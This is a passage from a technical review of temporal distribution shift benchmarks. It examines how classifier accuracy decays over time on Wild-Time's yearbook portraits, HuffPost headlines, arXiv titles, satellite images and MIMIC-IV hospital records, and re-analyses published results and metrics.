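| DINOv3-S, frozen | 21.6 million | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features which make a network accurate within a period are also the first to go out of date. The large CNN loses 13.7 points and the small MLP only 7.1. (Their text gives 62.3% as the small MLP's starting accuracy, but that is its accuracy on later years.)

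The small MLP, however, starts only 19 points above guessing and loses more than a third of that margin, a slightly larger share than the large CNN loses. The large CNN is also the most accurate of all 21 models on later years. Someone choosing a model in 1970 for use in 1990 should care about its accuracy in 1990, and by that measure the usual advice to pick the most accurate model works well here.

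*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports a similar pattern for many versions of the CNN that Wild-Time uses on these portraits. In-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy mostly rise together, with a small trade-off only among the most accurate versions.

### Architecture, size and very small training sets

Size accounts for much of the difference in decay between the CNN and the MLP. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they did not match the families by capacity, and that the smallest MLP, CNN and residual network decay less than their larger versions. The large CNN has about 20 times as many parameters as the small MLP. The difference in decay shrinks from 6.6 points to 1.5 when the large CNN is compared with the large MLP, which is the same size. It is still 5.2 points between the small CNN and the small MLP,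 so architecture may matter more in small networks.

The sparse years before 1930 cause a less obvious problem. Models with a cutoff in those years had at most about 500 training portraits. The earliest cutoffs also leave the most later years to test on, so these models account for about a third of the cells in the later-year average. For 1905, every model's accuracy is a multiple of 10%, as five runs on two test portraits would produce. On later years those models score between 45% and 51%, so they have learned essentially nothing that could go out of date.

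This also affects the study's forgetting curves, which plot accuracy against the number of years since the cutoff. All the curves end near 50%. But every gap longer than 83 years starts from a cutoff before 1930, so accuracy at the longest gaps reflects the tiny size of the training sets as well as their age.

The order of the families changes at a cutoff with enough data. For models trained through 1944, the frozen encoders decay most, by 21.4 points on average, followed by the vision transformers at 20.3. The CNNs lose 16.7 points, the residual networks 16.2 and the MLPs 12.4. This is hard to reconcile with Holzinger and Colletti's conclusion that frozen encoders drift more gradually.

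Holzinger and Colletti computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the output, to find out what the networks rely on. With training data through 1950, the large CNN's map is scattered over the cheeks and mouth. With data through 1970, it narrows to two bright spots at the eyes. A residual network's map also narrows but stays more spread out, and the large MLP's map covers the whole frame, including the background. Holzinger and Colletti take the narrowing of the CNN's map as a sign that the CNN depends on precise details that are especially vulnerable to drift.

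The maps show a difference in where the networks get their information, but not that the area around the eyes changed more over the century than hair or collars did. A narrower map could simply result from 20 more years of training data. Holzinger and Colletti call their analysis descriptive and say they did not isolate the cues responsible.

### The same test on Amazon reviews

They repeated the experiment on 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, divided into 20 half-year periods. The model predicts a rating of one to five stars from the text. The score is a mean squared error that weights the five ratings equally, so lower is better. All the networks start from the same frozen representation of words, produced by the language model RoBERTa, but differ in how they combine the words.

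Networks that use word order fit the reviews best at first. A small recurrent network, which processes the words one after another, has an error of 0.680 on the last training period, compared with about 0.76 for networks that average the words. The recurrent networks then decay more, by up to 0.128, compared with 0.075 to 0.089 for the averaging networks. Separate frozen encoders start with higher errors, but one of them, DeBERTa-v3, has the smallest decay, at 0.043.

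Holzinger and Colletti write that the ranking eventually reverses, which is true for models trained only on the first half of 2014. The small recurrent network then has an error of 1.073 on later reviews, while the best averaging network has 0.972. With training data through the first half of 2020, the recurrent network again has the lower error, 0.715 compared with 0.793. Over all cutoffs, the recurrent networks are more accurate on later reviews than the averaging ones, so the reversal seems to depend on having only half a year of training data.

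### Two classes and a thousand pixels

Yearbook takes little compute to use, which helps explain its popularity. Holzinger and Colletti trained and tested more than 10,000 models on it in about 33 GPU-hours, whereas the Amazon experiment took about 250 GPU-hours for far fewer models. Yearbook also has 84 usable years, enough to fill in a large accuracy matrix. The two classes stay roughly balanced, so label shift probably explains little of the drop in accuracy.

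The size of the drop is harder to interpret because it comes from one particular division of the years. With a different division, ordinary training reached 87.9% in Xie and colleagues' experiments. The small images may also make the drop larger. At 32 by 32 pixels, the outline of the hair and the shape of the collar, which change with fashion, survive better than fine facial detail. A model trained and tested on sharper portraits might rely more on the face and show a smaller drop.

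Because the task has only two labels, it also leaves out some common problems. No new category can appear after 1970, and a model cannot confuse an old category with a growing one. The labels mean the same thing in 2013 as in 1930, even though a haircut may stop being a sign of one sex.

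## HuffPost and arXiv: sorting headlines and paper titles

Unlike the two labels of the school portraits, the categories of a text collection can change over the years, as when a news site renames its sections or a research repository opens new subject areas. In Wild-Time's two text tasks, a model reads a HuffPost headline or an arXiv paper title and picks one category. With ordinary training, accuracy drops 9.0 points on later headlines and 7.8 on later titles.

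### Eleven news categories out of 41

The headlines come from a public collection of about 200,000 HuffPost articles, each tagged with one of 41 categories. Yao and colleagues kept only the 11 categories that occur in every year: Black Voices, Business, Comedy, Crime, Entertainment, Impact, Queer Voices, Science, Sports, Tech and Travel. That left 63,907 headlines. The training set has 35,558 headlines from 2012 to 2015, and the later test set has 24,397 from 2016 to 2018.

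The main text of the Wild-Time paper says the HuffPost data runs from 2012 to 2022, but its overview figure and appendix say 2012 to 2018. The shorter period is correct, because the yearly counts in the appendix end in 2018 and add up to the full dataset.

The Tech category includes a training headline about an app that failed Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign and a test headline about a Tesla crash and the car's Autopilot. An editor would probably have filed both under Tech in either year, but the names and events in the headlines change, which is covariate shift. A model that learned to recognize technology stories partly from the product names of 2012 has fewer familiar cues in 2018.

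Keeping only the lasting categories ensures that the correct category is always one the model saw in training, but it also removes part of the real shift. A classifier deployed at the end of 2015 would have got every headline in a new section wrong, and it might have kept assigning headlines to sections that no longer existed. Nobody could have applied this filter in 2015, since it depends on which categories survived until 2018.

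The 11 categories exclude politics, although the test period begins with a presidential election year. HuffPost presumably covered politics in all seven years, so its tags must have changed as well as its news. The 9-point drop therefore covers only the site's most stable tags, and the drop over all 41 categories would probably be larger.

### Two million titles, dated by their last update

The arXiv task has 2,057,952 papers and 172 categories. A paper can appear in several categories, and its primary category is the label. The model trains on titles from 2007 to 2016, and the later test uses titles from 2017 to 2022.

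Yao and colleagues sorted the arXiv papers by when their records were last updated, not by when they were submitted. This gives 229,161 papers for 2009 but only 56,295 for 2010. The 2009 figure cannot be a count of new papers, because arXiv received only about 182,000 in all of 2021, when it was much larger. It received just under two million papers between 1991 and the end of 2021, so the dataset must contain nearly all of them, with those from before 2007 filed under later years. A physics paper from 1998 whose record was updated in 2018 counts as a test example from 2018. Old papers in the test years probably make the measured loss smaller than it would be with a split by submission date.

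Training also stopped early, after 6,000 updates of 64 titles each. That is 384,000 titles, or about 38% of the training set. Longer training might raise accuracy in both periods, and the gap between them could widen or narrow.

Unlike HuffPost, the arXiv task is not limited to lasting categories, and new ones opened during the test years. The *Electrical Engineering and Systems Science archive* dates from 18 September 2017, and the *Announcement of new Economics (econ) archive* (2017) came eight days later. The two archives together received about 5% of new papers in 2021. If no earlier paper carried their labels, a model trained on papers through 2016 would misclassify all of these papers, however well it handled changes in language.

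Some older arXiv papers probably carry labels for categories that did not exist when they were submitted. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2017* now list 60 electrical engineering papers for January of that year, eight months before the archive opened. In 2019, arXiv also merged its computer science category for systems and control with a new one in electrical engineering. Some of the 6.2 points that Wild-Time's control gained by training on all years may come from examples of the new categories.

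### A phrase that moved from security to machine learning

Computer science overtook high-energy physics in yearly arXiv submissions in 2012. By 2021, it had about 61,000 new papers, compared with about 10,000 in high-energy physics, and made up a third of all submissions. Machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics drove much of the growth. The resulting label shift is large, and it matters more for titles than for longer texts. A short title often fits several categories, so a classifier has to rely on how common each category was in its training data.

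As an example of change on arXiv, Yao and colleagues cite the phrase "neural network attack", which was at first popular in computer security and later became more prevalent in machine learning. The same words now go with a different label, which looks like concept drift. However, label shift alone could produce the same result. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a title with this phrase belongs to security (S) and not machine learning (M) are

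P(S | phrase) / P(M | phrase) = [P(phrase | S) / P(phrase | M)] · [P(S) / P(M)]

Suppose that the phrase is always three times as common in security titles as in machine learning titles. When the two categories are the same size, the odds are 3 to 1 that a title with the phrase is from security, so security is the better guess. Once machine learning has six times as many papers as security, the odds are 3 to 6, and machine learning is the better guess, even though the wording of titles in each field hasn't changed.

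The numbers are invented, and Yao and colleagues give no counts for the real phrase. Machine learning researchers may also have taken up the topic, which would raise P(phrase | M). If only the sizes of the categories have changed, someone who knows the new sizes can correct the model's predictions without new labelled titles, but that correction is not enough if researchers now write about different things.

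In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues measured some of these changes separately. They compiled eight English text tasks, compared the mix of labels in each period with that in the first, and counted how many of the 10,000 most frequent words any two periods share. They did not try to divide the loss in performance between changes in language and changes in the task, which they consider difficult to disentangle.

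Luu and colleagues' results show that label shift does not fully explain the drop in performance over time. In one task, a model identifies which of three news organizations published an article. They balanced the three labels, yet performance still fell by about 5.5 points for each year between the training and test data. In another task, the model identifies how an article frames its subject, for example as a matter of gun control. The label mix changed a great deal, but performance fell by only about 1 point per year.

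### Eight points of accuracy or two points of AUC

Holzinger and Colletti repeated their comparison of network types on arXiv papers and found much smaller losses than Wild-Time did. They say Wild-Time reported a loss of roughly 20% on arXiv, but that figure is for the whole suite, not arXiv alone. The two tasks also differ in almost every respect.

| | Wild-Time | Holzinger and Colletti |
|---|---|---|
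| Text | Title | Title and abstract |
| Categories | 172 | 7 |
| Correct answers per paper | One | One or more |
| Score | Accuracy | Macro AUC |
| Last training year | 2016 | Each year from 2000 to 2024 |
| Loss on later papers | 7.8 points | 2.7 to 3.4 points |

The range in the last row covers the networks trained on top of RoBERTa's frozen representation of the words. Most of the separate frozen encoders lost about as much, but ELECTRA lost 7.3 points and DeBERTa-v3 lost 6.5.

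Macro AUC is less sensitive to label shift than accuracy. AUC depends only on how a model ranks papers in a category against papers outside it, and the macro average counts all seven categories equally. If the number of machine learning papers doubles, the AUC for machine learning need not change. Label shift still has some effect, because it changes the mix of papers outside each category.

The seven categories are also easier to tell apart. Four are in physics (two in high-energy physics, plus quantum physics and general relativity), and three are in computer science (machine learning, computer vision and artificial intelligence). Security is not among them, so the model cannot confuse security with machine learning when it classifies a paper on attacking neural networks. If a paper is listed under both machine learning and computer vision, both count as correct, whereas Wild-Time accepts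 only the primary category. An abstract also gives the model far more words, and an unfamiliar term in the title is less of a problem when the abstract explains it.

Which model lost less depends on how the loss is calculated. Holzinger and Colletti also report results for models trained through 2016, Wild-Time's cutoff. Their medium-sized transformer scored 98.7% on papers from 2016 and 96.5% on papers from later years, a loss of 2.2 points, or about 5% of its lead over the 50% expected from guessing. Wild-Time's model lost about 15% of its lead. But the transformer's errors grew more proportionally. Its share of wrongly ranked pairs nearly tripled, from 1.3% to 3.5%, while Wild-Time's error rate rose by about a sixth, from 46.2% to 54.1%.

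Recent papers also seem to be harder to classify. The same transformer scored only 96.5% on papers from 2024 even when its training data ran through 2024. If the scores of up-to-date models fell steadily between 2016 and 2024, they would average about 97.3% over the later years, and only about 0.8 of the 2.2 points would come from old training data. A plausible reason recent papers are harder to classify is that machine learning, computer vision and artificial intelligence have become more similar, which would make them harder to tell apart even for a model trained on recent papers.

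Holzinger and Colletti explain the small losses differently. In their view, RoBERTa already encodes most of what a model needs to recognize a paper's topic, so the shift does little to hurt performance.

### How much the loss depends on the task

Luu and colleagues found that performance decayed at very different rates across their eight tasks. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on labelled data from one period at a time, with about the same amount of data per period, and compared models from different periods on the same test set. Their scores are mostly F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

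The model that predicted a politician's party from a tweet lost 7.7 points per year. At the other extreme, the model that predicted a Yelp review's star rating lost about 0.3, which fits the small Yelp losses in *Wilds*. Losses could also differ widely between tasks on similar text. The model that labeled names in tweets as people, places or organizations lost only about 1 point per year.

The party task had an unusually strong label shift. In 2015, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A model trained on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on that year and 48.4 on 2020, about the same as guessing. A model trained on tweets from 2020 scored 78.0 on 2020, so the old training data accounts for about 30 points of the 43-point drop.

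Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, reached a milder conclusion, partly because they asked whether a fixed model gets worse over time and treated the benefit of newer training data separately. The table gives their F1 scores for RoBERTa. The old model was trained on the first period of each dataset, and the new model on the second-to-last. The tweets run from 2014 to 2019, the reviews from 2001 to 2018, and the *New York Times* articles in the other two tasks from 1987 to 2004.

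| Task | Old model, next period | Old model, last period | New model, last period | Gain from newer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 2.2 |
| Restoring capital letters in news | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 1.2 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 5.0 |
| Section of a news article | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 | 8.4 |

On tweets and reviews, the old model scored higher in the last test period than in the first one after its training. Agarwal and Nenkova conclude that models do not necessarily deteriorate over time, but the later test sets may just have been easier. On tweets, every model scored between 67 and 70 on 2018 data and between 77 and 80 on 2019 data, whatever its training year. On the same test set, newer training data helped in all four tasks.

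News section classification, the task most like HuffPost's, gained the most from newer data, and the old model's score on it clearly fell. A likely reason is that the people and events in the news keep changing, while reviewers praise and complain in much the same words for years. If so, the two text tasks in Wild-Time are of a kind where performance declines relatively fast, and their declines are weak evidence of how a sentiment classifier would fare.

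### Pretraining on text from the test years

DistilBERT, the encoder in both Wild-Time tasks, was pretrained on books and Wikipedia. According to Agarwal and Nenkova, that Wikipedia text may run to 2018, the last year of the HuffPost test. The labelled training headlines stop in 2015, but the encoder may have learned from later text to associate a name that emerged in 2017 with other technology companies, which no model built in 2015 could have done. This pretraining leakage would make the measured drop in performance too small. It should matter less for arXiv, where most of the test years come after 2018.

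Pretraining can help, with or without leakage. Agarwal and Nenkova trained a recurrent network on the news-section task, once with random word vectors and once with GloVe, a set of word vectors pretrained on web text. Training on newer data raised the score in the last period by 20.6 points with random vectors and by 9.7 with GloVe. On the sentiment task, the gain was about 22 points with either set of vectors.

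To separate leakage from the general benefit of pretraining, one can compare encoders whose pretraining text ends before the test years with encoders whose text does not. The size of the encoder seems to matter more than the date of its text. On finding names in tweets from 2019, newer training data raised the score by 8.9 points with GloVe, which came out in 2014 and so contains nothing from the later tweets. The gain was only 2.2 points with the large version of RoBERTa, whose pretraining text extends into 2019. But it was 9.0 points with DistilBERT, which also had text from the later years, and 4.5 with the large version of BERT, which was pretrained on the same data as DistilBERT. Agarwal and Nenkova also consider leakage an unlikely explanation for their results.

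The arXiv results of Holzinger and Colletti suggest the same thing. ModernBERT, an encoder released in 2024, was probably pretrained on much newer text than BERT, released in 2018. But with a training cutoff of 2016, the frozen ModernBERT lost 2.4 points on later papers and the frozen BERT lost 2.5. However, sorting papers into seven broad categories may be too easy a task for newer pretraining text to help.

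Recent language models make HuffPost harder to interpret. On the later headlines, *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* reports error rates of 29.2% for DistilBERT, 30.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 19.3% for LLaMA-3 with 8 billion. On arXiv titles, the figures are 54.1%, 53.2% and 43.5%. LLaMA-3 makes fewer errors on headlines from 2016 to 2018 than Wild-Time's DistilBERT made on held-out headlines from its own training years. Qwen3 and LLaMA-3 both came out long after 2018 and probably had news from the test years in their pretraining data, but only LLaMA-3 improved much on DistilBERT. This again suggests that model size matters more than the dates of the pretraining data. Without scores on the training years, we can't tell how much LLaMA-3's own performance drops on later headlines.

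Further pretraining on newer text, without newer labels, does little for some tasks. Luu and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on unlabelled tweets from 2020 before training it on party labels from 2015. Its score on 2020 data rose from 48.4 to 50.8, while the model trained on labels from 2020 scored 78.0. On a task using computer science abstracts, further pretraining helped much more, but the date of the text hardly mattered. A model trained on labels from before 2000 scored 57.2 on abstracts from 2010 to 2016. Further pretraining on scientific text from before 2000 raised this to 66.4, and text from 2010 to 2016 raised it to 66.8.

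None of these comparisons changes only the date of the pretraining text. A direct test would be to pretrain the same network several times, on equal amounts of text ending in different years, and then train each copy on the same labelled headlines. Agarwal and Nenkova recommended such an experiment but left it to future work because of the computing time it would take.

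## FMoW-Time: land use in satellite images

In FMoW-Time, a model classifies a colour satellite image of 224 by 224 pixels as one of 62 types of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. Unlike headlines and paper titles, satellite images have a location as well as a date, so a set of later images may also show different parts of the world. With ordinary training, accuracy falls by an average of only 4 points on later images, the smallest average loss in Wild-Time, but it falls far more in Africa.

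### From WILDS to Wild-Time

The original Functional Map of the World has more than a million images, and its task was to classify a place from a sequence of images taken at different times. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues treated each image as a separate example, shrank the images, and removed everything after 2012 from the training set, which left 141,696 images in total. They trained their models on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2012, tuned them on images from 2013 to 2015, and tested them on images from 2016 and 2017.

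The training, validation and test sets share no locations, so a model cannot get a later image right just because it trained on an earlier image of the same building. The held-out images from the training years also show new locations. Familiar places therefore cannot raise in-distribution (ID) accuracy, although familiar yearbooks may raise it on Yearbook.

For Wild-Time, Yao and colleagues combined the later validation and test images into one test set of 42,023 images from 2013 to 2017. (They write in the main text that training runs to 2015, but the yearly counts add up only if it stops after 2012.) Their second protocol, Eval-Stream, tests on every image from a later year, including those from the WILDS training locations, so a model can train on a building in 2009 and be tested on it in 2010.

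*Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) divides the years differently from Wild-Time, using the first five time periods for training and the last five for testing, so its scores are not directly comparable with Wild-Time's.

### What changes besides the buildings

Satellite images change over the years because people put up new buildings and use land differently, and because the photography changes. Viewing angles and cloud cover vary, and new sensors come into use, such as those on the WorldView-3 satellite, which began operating in 2014. Koh and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in accuracy when WorldView-3 images arrived but found a gradual decline, which suggests that this satellite's sensors were not the main cause.

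The dataset also has far fewer images from Africa and Oceania than from other regions, and the African images show a different mix of land uses, with many more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) also cites the uneven amount of data across regions as a reason to test models across both time and place.

### A small average loss and a large one in Africa

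The table shows accuracy in percent for the ERM model in WILDS, a DenseNet-121 like the one in Wild-Time. The drops are calculated from the regional scores.

| Region | 2002–2012 | 2016–2017 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | 2.8 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | 3.5 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | 5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | 10.8 |
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| All images | 59.7 | 53.0 | 6.7 |

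Africa is one of the model's two best regions on the earlier images but by far its worst on the later ones. Accuracy there falls by almost 37 points. Koh and colleagues report a smaller drop of 26 points in worst-region accuracy because they compare the worst region in each period, which is usually Europe in the earlier period and Africa in the later one.

They also remark that accuracy does not suffer in Oceania, although it has the fewest training images. Oceania has the highest accuracy on later images, but its accuracy fell by nearly 11 points, more than in any region except Africa.

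Overall accuracy depends on the share of test images from each region. The regional scores average 53.0% only if roughly one in nine of the later images comes from Africa. If half did, the same model would score about 44%, and the loss over time would look more than twice as large. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) makes a related point about worst-region accuracy, which reflects shifts in both time and region.

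Accuracy also falls further in later years. On validation images from 2013 to 2015, the model scores 1.7 points lower than on those from before 2013. On test images from 2017, it scores 48.1%, which is 11.6 points lower than on those from before 2013. The average for 2016 and 2017 implies about 55% for 2016. Wild-Time's loss is smaller than the loss in WILDS partly because its average includes 2013 to 2015, when accuracy fell little. But the 2017 score pools all regions, so it could be low because the world had changed more by then, because more of that year's images came from Africa, or both.

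Someone who checked performance by region in 2012 would not have foreseen the problem, because performance was worst in Europe then. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* addresses this by searching the earlier validation images for groups on which a model does badly, before any later data exist.

### Adding later images to the training set

Koh and colleagues ran a mixed-to-test control, replacing half of the training images with images from 2013 to 2017. The total number of training images stayed the same, and the later training images were separate from the test images, which makes this a cleaner control than Wild-Time's.

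| Test images | Trained on 2002–2012 | Trained on both periods | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2016–2017 | 53.0 | 57.4 | 4.4 |
| 2017 only | 48.1 | 54.3 | 6.2 |
| Worst region, 2016–2017 | 32.3 | 48.6 | 16.3 |

Training on newer images recovers about two-thirds of the 6.7-point average loss, so the age of the training data explains most of that loss. It also recovers 16 points in the worst region. Koh and colleagues conclude that a large gap between regions appears only when time and region change together. The gap does shrink with newer images, but the model trained on both periods still scores almost 9 points lower in the worst region than on average.

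They suggest that label shift may explain part of the drop, because land use in the African images differs so much from land use elsewhere. But a fixed difference between Africa and other regions cannot explain the whole drop, since the model classified 69% of the earlier African images correctly. The African images must have changed, either because Africa changed or because the later images show different countries and kinds of places.

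The control does not show whether the model improved because it saw newer images or because it saw more images of Africa, since the later training images may also include more African ones. Training on equal numbers of African images from each period could separate the two effects, if there are enough early ones.

### Training one year at a time

In Wild-Time, ERM, which pools all the training years, scores 58.1% on held-out images from those years and 54.1% on images from later years. Fine-tuning, the simplest form of incremental training, trains on one year at a time, in order, starting each year from the previous year's model. It scores 47.7% and 44.2%, and three more elaborate incremental methods score within a point of it.

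Fine-tuning loses 3.5 points between the two periods, slightly less than ERM. Its score on later images is low because it is about 10 points worse than ERM in both periods, not because it is more sensitive to drift.

A likely reason is that most of the early years have very few images.

| Year | Training images | Images per class, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1,455 | 23 |
| 2007 | 1,338 | 22 |
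| 2009 | 6,454 | 104 |
| 2012 | 21,404 | 345 |

Under Eval-Stream, the model trains on each year for 500 updates of 64 images, or 32,000 images. The year 2007 has only 1,338 images, so the model sees each one about 24 times and could easily memorize them. In 2012 it sees each image only once or twice. On HuffPost and arXiv, by contrast, even the smallest training year has at least about 300 examples per category. Fine-tuning there scores within a point of ERM on later HuffPost headlines and more than 4 points higher on later arXiv titles.

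The shortage of images in some years probably doesn't fully explain why fine-tuning does worse than ERM, since three-quarters of the satellite training images come from 2010 to 2012, the last years that the incremental model trains on. Yao and colleagues also repeated the experiment with only 30% of each year's images for training. ERM still reached 50.6% accuracy on later images, 6 points more than fine-tuning had reached with 90% of each year's images. Mixing the years seems to help even with fewer images. Repeated training on a few years with little data may also damage the general visual features that the network learned from ImageNet.

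*Towards Streaming Land Use Classification of Images with Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Iovine, Ziffer and colleagues, 2025) shows how unstable the yearly updates can be. Under Eval-Stream, fine-tuning averaged 27.3% on held-out images from the year it had just trained on, but in its worst year it scored 1.8%, about the same as guessing among 62 classes. A pipeline that keeps the image features fixed and updates only a simple classifier on top averaged 28.6% and never fell below 22.5%. But on images from the next six years, the pipeline averaged only 21.4%, compared with 27.1% for fine-tuning, so its stable updates did not make it better at classifying later images.

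### Separating slow adaptation from harder years

In their 2026 paper, Iovine and colleagues build several metrics on an accuracy matrix, in which A(t, τ) is the accuracy in year τ of a model from year t. The basic quantity is the ratio of old to up-to-date accuracy from the first section, which they call the temporal transfer ratio:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

A year that is harder for every model lowers both the old model's score and the new model's, so their ratio can stay near 1. Iovine and colleagues cap the ratio at 1 when the old model does better.

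The temporal adaptation score (TAS) applies the same idea to the next n years together:

TAS(t) = [A(t, t+1) + … + A(t, t+n)] / [A(t+1, t+1) + … + A(t+n, t+n)]

The stability horizon (SH) is the longest gap at which the old model still reaches a chosen share δ of up-to-date accuracy:

SH(t) = the largest h for which g(t, t+h) ≥ δ

The drift horizon (DH) adds up changes in accuracy, ignoring a small tolerance ε each year, until the total passes a threshold λ:

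d_h = |A(t, t+h) − A(t, t)|

S_h = the larger of 0 and S_{h−1} + d_h − ε, with the total starting at zero

DH(t) = the smallest h for which S_h > λ

For example, in the invented matrix from the first section, the period-2 model scores 86 and 76 on the next two periods, while up-to-date models score 89 and 84. Its TAS is 162/173, or 0.94. The ratios for the individual periods are 0.97 and 0.90, so with δ = 0.95 its stability horizon is one period. Its accuracy on its own period was 91, so the changes are 0.05 and 0.15. Subtracting ε = 0.02 from each change gives a running total of 0.03 and then 0.16, so with λ = 0.15 the drift horizon is two periods.

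Unlike the other metrics, the drift horizon does not divide by up-to-date accuracy, so it counts a harder year as drift. It also counts an easier year as drift because it uses the absolute change. The formula uses a threshold that the researcher picks and contains no significance test, although Iovine and colleagues describe the drift horizon as the point where a decline becomes statistically significant.

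### What the metrics show on the satellite images

Iovine and colleagues set δ to 0.6 and λ to 0.15 and followed each model for up to six years. The table gives five of their six methods. Synaptic intelligence (SI) limits changes to weights that mattered for earlier data, and A-GEM stores a small set of past examples. The last row shows the pipeline with fixed image features. ERM here trains on each year separately.

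| Method | ID (%) | OOD (%) | TAS (%) | SH (years) | DH (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, one year at a time | 31.9 | 25.7 | 74.6 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 32.5 | 27.1 | 75.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| SI | 30.8 | 26.8 | 80.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| A-GEM | 16.2 | 6.9 | 42.9 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| Fixed features | 32.8 | 21.3 | 63.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

The 31.9% for ERM is also the most direct evidence on years with few images. A model trained on a single year of images classifies only that share of the year's held-out images correctly, compared with 58% for Wild-Time's pooled model.

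The years with few images also distort the ratio. A model from 2007 has trained on 1,338 images, and its accuracy in 2012 is divided by that of a model trained on 21,404 images from 2012, so the ratio would be low even if nothing had changed in those five years. ERM's OOD accuracy and TAS together imply that up-to-date models average about 34% accuracy on the later years, slightly more than the 31.9% on the starting years. The table therefore gives no sign that later images are harder, but the growing amount of training data could hide such an effect.

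SI has the highest TAS even though fine-tuning is more accurate in both periods, so a high TAS does not mean that a method is the best choice, either. SI's score is higher partly because its own up-to-date models are weaker.

The drift horizons are all between 6.0 and 6.7 years largely because of how Iovine and colleagues count, though they interpret the similarity as a common limit on how long models can adapt. A model that never passes the threshold within six years gets a value of 7, which happened for eight of the ten starting years with fine-tuning. Even A-GEM, which learns very little, has a drift horizon of 6.3, because its accuracy is already too low to fall much further.

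### The same metrics on Yearbook

On the school portraits, the average TAS is between 96.2% and 97.8% for all seven methods. For each method, it is within a percentage point of OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, which requires no new metric. Most years are both a starting year and a later year, so differences in difficulty between years largely cancel in the average.

The metrics are more informative for single starting years. The fixed-feature pipeline's drop around 1970, which the first section described, came mostly from harder portraits, and the pipeline's lowest TAS for any starting year is 89.3%. ERM's lowest TAS is 73.1%, and its lowest OOD accuracy is 70.3%. If both of ERM's lows belong to the same starting year, up-to-date models would have scored about 96% on the portraits that followed. Those portraits would not have been especially hard, and ERM's accuracy would have been low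 because the old model was out of date.

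## MIMIC-IV: predicting outcomes for hospital patients

A model can fail even at the hospital whose records it was trained on, once enough years have passed. Wild-Time's two medical tasks, predicting death in hospital and readmission within 15 days, use MIMIC-IV, a database of patients who came to the emergency department or intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. With ordinary training, the AUC for predicting death falls by 18 points on later patients, and accuracy on readmission falls by almost 12 points. A change in how American hospitals record diagnoses may explain much of the drop on the mortality task.

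### Predicting from billing codes

The dataset has 270,617 hospital admissions, each of which is one example. Yao and colleagues report a total of 216,487, but that counts only the training portions. The model trains on 116,565 admissions from 2008 to 2013, and the test on later years uses 124,907 from 2014 to 2019. The tasks probably cover hospital admissions in general, not just intensive care. Yao and colleagues describe the data as intensive care records, but the files their software reads include no table of intensive care stays.

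The input is a list of codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), each marked as a diagnosis or a treatment. It does not include the patient's age, blood pressure or laboratory results.

Staff finalize diagnosis codes only after the patient has left or died, so the mortality task is not really a forecast. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, predicted death in MIMIC-IV from these codes alone and reached an AUC of 97.6 with logistic regression. Among the most informative codes were cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. A hospital could not use such a model during the patient's stay. Readmission is less affected because it happens after the stay that the codes describe.

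Many patients appear in MIMIC-IV more than once. Ramadan and colleagues counted 422,534 admissions from 180,640 patients. Yao and colleagues hold out admissions at random, so the in-distribution (ID) test set probably includes patients whose other admissions are in the training set, which may raise the ID score.

### Four periods, two of them for training

To protect privacy, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2021) moves each patient's dates into the future by a random number of days. The gaps between one patient's visits stay correct, but two patients with admissions in "2130" may have come to the hospital in different years. The only link to the real calendar is one anchor year per patient, for which the database gives a three-year range: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 or 2017–2019.

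Even these blocks are approximate. Suppose a patient's anchor year is 2158 and its range is 2011–2013. An admission in 2158 belongs to that block, but an admission in 2160 took place between 2013 and 2015, which could be on either side of Wild-Time's cut. Yao and colleagues do not explain how they assign such admissions.

Two training blocks give very little evidence about a trend. If 10% of patients receive some treatment in the first block and 12% in the second, a straight line predicts 14% and 16% for the test blocks. A single jump between the training blocks, or growth that is about to level off, would fit the same two numbers. A third training block could help distinguish these patterns. In their settings for methods that treat stretches of time as domains, Yao and colleagues list windows of three periods for both hospital tasks, one more than the training data contains.

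### Changes in patients and in medical practice

Yao and colleagues mention new treatments and changing patient demographics as reasons why medical models go out of date, but they don't measure either. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) report some figures for adults in intensive care at the same hospital in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*. The share of white patients fell from 75% in 2008–2010 to 61% in 2017–2019. The average age rose only from 63 to 64, and the share who died within a week stayed between 7.1% and 7.4%. Label shift is therefore unlikely to explain a large drop in how well models predict death, at least among these patients.

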